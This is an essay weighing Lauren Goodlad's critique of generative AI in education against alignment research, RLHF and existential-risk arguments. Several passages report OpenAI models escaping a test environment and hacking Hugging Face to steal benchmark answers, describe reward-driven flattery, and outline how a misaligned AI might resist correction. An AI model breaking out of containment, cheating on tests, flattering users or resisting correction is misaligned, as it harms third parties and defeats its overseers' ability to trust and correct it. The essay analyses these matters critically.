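Goodlad quotes the antitrust writer Matthew Stoller's remark that "between ten and twenty men" are directing the spending on AI. She calls that spending a speculative bubble and repeats an estimate that it is 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble. The estimate appears to come from Julien Garran, an analyst whose calculation also counted housing, offices and venture capital, so it is a poor measure of AI spending.

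Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect about half a trillion dollars in combined capital spending that year, much of it for AI. OpenAI said its annualized revenue was just over $20 billion at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, since data centers last for years and serve other businesses too, but it shows how much growth investors are counting on.

Investors are still buying. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026 and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). High share prices are consistent with a bubble, so they don't refute Goodlad's view, but they don't confirm it either. Whether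 she is right depends on whether revenue catches up before the chips wear out.

The guide's fall 2025 edition goes further and describes generative AI as struggling to find a foothold in business and everyday life. The claim about everyday life was already wrong, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that October. Goodlad could answer that companies put chatbots into software people already have, as Microsoft did with hers, and that wide use does not necessarily mean wide demand. That would be a fair point about market power, but it would not support the claim that generative AI is struggling to find a foothold.

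DeepSeek complicates the claim about concentration as well. It published R1's weights for anyone to download, so a university can run the model without an account at an American company. But training a leading model still takes more money and computing power than most governments can find.

### Why the guide rejects "responsible use"

The guide argues that the industry wants schools because they can supply customers and legitimacy. It has many authors, and the Critical AI initiative now maintains it with the journal's editors and Design Justice Labs, so its positions aren't Goodlad's alone.

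They argue that the harms come from how a few companies gather data, hire labor and make money. A student who uses a chatbot politely, checks its facts and cites it changes none of this. Teachers who call such conduct "ethical" or "responsible" therefore help "whitewash" the industry. Citation is their clearest example. A footnote to ChatGPT identifies the product the student used but not the writers whose work the answer drew on, and those writers get no credit or payment from it.

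In place of responsible use, the guide proposes five critical AI literacies:

1. Telling the AI of science fiction apart from technologies that exist.
2. Understanding how generative AI works, including its data, its human labor and its harms.
3. Separating hype from useful information.
4. Knowing how a chatbot differs from a search engine, and the problems of using one for research.
5. Understanding the dangers of the ELIZA effect.

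The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to credit a chatbot with a mind. It is named after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions, yet people confided in it. Stone, Goodlad and Natalie Sammons argued in a 2024 history of chatbots that OpenAI abandoned decades of good practice when it built a system that calls itself "I". The guide adds that companies now make money from the effect through companion products and advertising. It also cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week express suicidal intent to ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT has so many users, the estimate can't establish that chatbots cause this distress, but it does show how many people confide in one about it.

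The guide opposes both bans and shaming. It discourages teachers from policing students and notes that official policies at some campuses now encourage chatbot use. The guide opposes only a general ban, since one of its sample syllabus statements prohibits generative AI for every assignment in a course. Another permits it if students take responsibility for errors, attach their prompts and reflect on the result. This is effectively a responsible-use policy, and a sensible one, so the argument against responsible use is too strong if it condemns it. Individual conduct cannot fix the industry, but it can protect classmates from having their essays put into a chatbot, which the guide itself treats as a serious offense.

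The same objection applies to AI literacy. A student's understanding of every stage of a model's training does not raise anyone's pay. Goodlad's best reply is that literacy prepares people to make decisions together. According to the Franklin Humanities Institute, her September 2026 talk called for institutions to share decisions about AI "from the ground up". A faculty that knows how chatbots work can refuse a contract or demand terms, which a single careful user can't do.

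But knowledge alone doesn't produce that power. WageIndicator reports that Kenya's Data Labelers Association has campaigned for two years, and that its members now see contracts of three or six months on new projects at one outsourcing company. Whatever gains workers made there came from organizing. Literacy meets the objection only where it leads to similar action, and the guide covers assignments much more fully than contracts.

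In resobscura's *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, a historian at the University of California, Santa Cruz, agrees that chatbots are damaging education by making effort optional, but he wants teachers to build their own AI assignments before companies do it for them. In one of his own assignments, students read Darwin, then play the young naturalist in a simulated Galápagos, and also write an essay in class. He warns that well-funded students may get thoughtful assignments like this while others get commercial "learning tools". Goodlad could accept much of this, since a teacher designs the tool for a particular task.

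### What the learning studies found

Goodlad and Stone use the phrase "myth of frictionless knowing" for the idea that technology can deliver knowledge without effort. Goodlad says this myth leads people to see producing more in less time as progress, even though learning requires the activity that the machine removes. She supports this with several experiments.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practiced with their books and notes. A second could also use a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used a tutor version with hints from teachers and instructions not to give away answers. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, the students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those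 who had used only books and notes, while the tutor group scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

The guide reports that students taught by chatbot suffered "substantial learning loss", but it leaves out the tutor version, which largely removed the harm. The tutor's results are still only weak support for AI, since a large gain in practice produced no clear gain on the exam. The tutor also relied on what teachers knew about their students' mistakes, which fits Goodlad's view that experts should shape such tools.

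Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT studied essay writing, which is closer to Goodlad's concern. They had three groups, 54 people in all, write short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, while sensors recorded electrical activity in their brains. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from their own essays, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Brain regions also showed less coordinated activity in the ChatGPT group. The simplest explanation for the quotation result is that people remember less of what they did not compose. The brain recordings are harder to interpret, because less coordinated activity during a task does not necessarily mean less learning. Only 18 people returned for the fourth session, in which the researchers switched who had the chatbot, so the study provides little evidence about lasting effects.

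The evidence on AI in learning is thin. Of the 1,686 papers in a Stanford review from November 2026, only 52 could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This supports Goodlad's opposition to chatbot first drafts more than it supports the view that every educational use does the same kind of harm.

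### Which model, and when

The difference between Bastani's two chatbots came from their instructions and the teachers' hints, and critics of the whole industry can easily miss such details. In *Critical Machine Learning Studies*, Offert and Raley complain that critical AI scholars tend to interpret "artificial intelligence" as a topic of public discussion and neglect the models. Because models change quickly, Offert and Raley want critics to study "snapshots", particular systems at particular times. They don't name Goodlad, and they agree that humanists should speak out about the exploitation of workers.

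Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) criticize the use of single examples more sharply in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*. A chatbot draws its answers from a range of probable ones, so one bad answer reveals little about how often it fails. They call collecting such answers "humanities red teaming", after the security practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Critics once made much of image generators that drew hands with extra fingers, but newer models fixed this flaw. Offert and Dhaliwal want a better critique, and they think the real failures are deeper than these anecdotes show.

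The guide is partly open to this charge. It cites a Google summary from May 2024 that called Barack Obama a Muslim president, which is the kind of anecdote the critics mean. It also cites a 2025 Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 news articles. The test used a proper sample, but the product has since changed. The guide's statement that chatbots do not work by searching the web is also out of date, because many now do, as one of its own notes acknowledges. A narrower problem remains, because a chatbot may still link to a page that isn't the source of what it wrote.

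The guide repeats an estimate that asking ChatGPT a question takes about ten times as much energy as a web search. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a typical question to GPT-4o uses about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the older figure and roughly what Google once reported for a search. Long reasoning tasks use far more. Total energy use also depends on how many questions people ask. The guide's case is stronger on total use, since data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and companies are still building more.

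## How her approach differs from alignment research

In their teaching guide, Goodlad and Stoerger call GPT models "misaligned" for reliable human use, a term they link to OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They take this misalignment as a sign of how heavily chatbots depend on hidden labor, whereas OpenAI's researchers responded to it by hiring people and training the model again.

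### What OpenAI meant by "misaligned"

Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to the training objective of predicting the next word, because a model can do that well without following instructions. Their abstract also says that large models "are not aligned with their users", which gives the guide's paraphrase some basis. But the guide applies the term to GPT systems in general, including chatbots that have since been trained with the method the paper proposed as a remedy.

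For that training, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and to rank between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt. The reward model, which learns to predict those rankings, gives every answer a score *r*. For each pair of answers, training lowered the quantity

−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

where σ turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model gives an 88% chance that a person would choose it, and the quantity is about 0.13. If the preferred answer scores 2 points lower, the quantity is about 2.13, and training corrects the scores much more strongly. OpenAI then trained the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that had learned from the sample answers. Without such a penalty, a model can drift toward answers that the reward model overrates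 and people dislike.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to an original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it did no better on tests of bias, and it sometimes accepted false premises. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons. These figures describe models from early 2022 and are weak evidence about current ones.

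The guide and the paper differ most over the contractors. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues say that the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. They add that the contractors' preferences may reflect being paid for the work. OpenAI's researchers thus treat the terms of employment as a possible source of bias in the data, while Goodlad and Stoerger treat them as a question of justice. The forty contractors are not very well hidden, since the paper describes them in such detail, and they are poor evidence for the guide's "millions". But the guide is right that someone chatting with the finished product sees no sign of them.

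### The business model and the training run

Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that a business that builds a product on a language model may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which isn't necessarily what those people want. A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking until three in the morning, for example, may be doing what its owner intended. If alignment means doing what developers or users intend, someone still has to decide whose intentions take priority when they conflict, and better training cannot settle that.

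Goodlad begins with the companies' business model. The guide blames it for the harms of generative AI and expresses doubt that "mitigation" can do much about them. Alignment researchers more often look for the cause in training, which can reward behavior that nobody wanted.

Flattery shows how the two explanations can fit together. The guide cites research by Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, who found that people are drawn to chatbots that validate them, which gives companies a reason to train for flattery. An alignment researcher would add that if raters prefer agreeable answers, the reward model scores those answers higher, and the chatbot learns to flatter even though nobody intended it to. The company might then be slow to fix the problem because of its business model.

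Better ownership would not prevent every fault of this kind. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, calls this the first publicly known attack that an autonomous AI system designed and carried out. OpenAI had nothing to gain from the attack, and a public university that paid its data workers well and licensed every text could have had the same accident.

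Goodlad discusses the hack in "Intromaxxing", her introduction to the October 2026 issue of her journal. According to Critical AI's *SNEAK PREVIEW* (2026), she also discusses the craze for "token-maxxing", or using as much AI as possible.

### Extinction, "AGI" and present harms

Goodlad has written very little about alignment as a field of research, or about the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Her August 2026 interview mentions neither. The guide's reading list includes an article by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna whose title contrasts AI's real harms with "End-of-Humanity Hype", but its inclusion doesn't mean that Goodlad agrees with their argument.

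Goodlad criticizes predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In her essay on active language, she argues that enthusiasts who base these predictions on scaling laws confuse language with training data and forget that the data began as people speaking and writing to one another. A note in the guide describes AGI as a poorly defined concept that is often used as marketing and has ties to the history of eugenics.

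The complaint about the definition is easy to support. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits. Many researchers also shared Goodlad's doubts about scaling. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a March 2025 report in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up then-current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. But developers have since relied on more than scale, so the survey doesn't show what newer methods can do.

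The main argument for existential risk does not need the term AGI. It starts from the prediction that companies will build systems better than people at planning and operating computers. Training sometimes gives a system a goal that nobody intended. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls money and computing power, so a capable enough system with the wrong goal might resist correction, and people might not get a second chance to fix the mistake.

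This argument does not require a system to understand language as people do. The models that attacked Hugging Face did not need a desire to communicate with anyone. Goodlad's theory of language therefore does not refute the argument, though her doubts about AGI do apply to its first step. Skeptics can also question the later steps, because cheating on one test is not evidence of a lasting goal, and stealing the answers is very far from causing human extinction.

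Another objection is that the discussion draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the assumptions behind existential-risk arguments and concluded that such speculation hinders the regulation of present harms. They want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI becomes embedded in society, since any future AI will develop from those conditions. This is close to Goodlad's emphasis, and the guide repeatedly uses the phrase "actually existing harms".

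Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, argues that concern about present harms need not compete with concern about future ones. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organization that investigates automated decisions, took a similar middle position in 2025. Both were addressing the general dispute, not Goodlad in particular.

Some experimental evidence supports them. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured readers' worries, not how legislators divide their time or foundations their money, where one cause can easily crowd out another. Goodlad has good reason to prioritize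 present harms in a humanities journal, but that doesn't justify dismissing existential risk.

### Version numbers and rapid progress

When Goodlad and Stone mocked version numbers in the subtitle "Beyond Chatbot-K", they expected GPT-5 to appear soon after their special issue. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Goodlad calls it one of OpenAI's least impressive launches. In August 2026 she told University of California Press that some of the most powerful companies in history were doing their best "to create the perception" of very fast progress.

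Goodlad said the hype had moved on to "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer, and "agentic" systems, which connect a language model to other programs. She added that these often cost more to run than the workers they are supposed to replace. But she acknowledged that Anthropic's coding tool had hastened likely changes in how software developers work.

The Hugging Face attack, which became public the month before the interview, makes it hard to treat that progress as only a perception. A new version number can make a minor update look important, but the attack was an actual break-in at another company. Platformer reports that AI safety experts saw it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. One incident can't show how fast the technology is improving in general, but this one showed an ability that nobody had publicly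 seen in an AI system before.

Ability is not the same as reliability, though, and small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a job takes 20 steps, a system gets each one right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting through without a mistake is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Real systems can sometimes catch and correct their mistakes, so the true figure may be better. But the guide is still partly right about "persistent unreliability", even though these systems can now do things few of its readers would have expected.

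Goodlad is also right that companies benefit when people believe nobody can keep up with them. But her political argument doesn't depend on progress being slow. Progress can be fast without being inevitable, and rapid change gives the public more reason to demand a say. Many people who fear extinction want to slow AI down for this reason.

### What each side accepts as evidence

Alignment researchers usually want a rate measured in a controlled test, while Goodlad works mostly from history, journalism, workers' accounts and theories of language. Much of this difference comes from the questions they ask. Researchers can't learn how often a model deceives its users from a history of the factory system, or whether a writer agreed to the use of her novel from a benchmark.

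The disagreement is sharper when critics make claims about how models behave. Offert and Dhaliwal fault critical AI studies for relying on single examples, for using theories that grew out of earlier kinds of computing, and for a preoccupation with cause and effect in explaining algorithmic harm. InstructGPT shows why a simple causal explanation can mislead. Its output was less toxic than GPT-3's when Ouyang and colleagues told it to be respectful, but much more toxic than GPT-3's when they asked for toxic text. Blaming only the text that OpenAI had scraped from the web would miss the effects of the later training and the prompt.

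Test scores can mislead too. The OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark, so a high score means little unless someone checks how the system got it. Offert and Dhaliwal want critics to build on the humanities' existing strength in close analysis. Scholars could apply that skill to the long records AI agents leave of their work, which is one way Goodlad's colleagues could contribute directly to alignment research.

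### Who should decide

Alignment research already draws on the humanities. The philosopher Amanda Askell was one of Ouyang's coauthors at OpenAI and later led the writing of Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, a document that sets out the values and character the company wants its models to have. The January 2026 version explains the reasons behind those values at length, so that Claude can apply them to cases that no rule covers. Anthropic also asked outside experts to comment on it.

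Anthropic's constitution would not satisfy Goodlad's demand for public control, because the company decides who writes it, whom to consult and when to change it. Publishing the document lets outsiders point out where the company fails to follow it, but doesn't give them the power to make the company comply.

An earlier experiment, in 2023, came closer. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. But the company remained free to ignore the results in its products.

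Public control is also difficult because, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, nobody can train a system that fits everyone's preferences at once. They suggest that different groups might use different models, but add that a model made for one group could still affect everyone else. Goodlad's "humanities in the loop" faces the same problem. A university's students, teachers and administrators may want different things from a chatbot, and a general call for participation does not settle whose view should prevail.

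Hollis Robbins, a literary scholar at the University of Utah, doubts that ethics is the best thing the humanities can offer AI. This seriously challenges the idea that hiring philosophers will make a company good, because a humanities degree does not confer special authority about right and wrong. It is less of a problem for Goodlad, who mainly offers a theory of language and a knowledge of history. Her ethical demand is that everyone affected by a decision should share in making it, and humanists have no greater claim to do so than anyone else.

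Legislation is closer to what she wants, and here she has allies among people who worry about extinction. The guide gives a sympathetic account of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, and quotes the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who called it "modest" and said that its failure would show the power of money in American politics. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. To prevent disasters such as mass casualties, it would have required the developers of these models to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and submit to outside audits. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI.

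Goodlad and Stoerger discuss the bill in terms of the concentration of power and don't mention extinction. They could also have mentioned its plan for a public computing cluster, which would have given university researchers some independence from the large companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.
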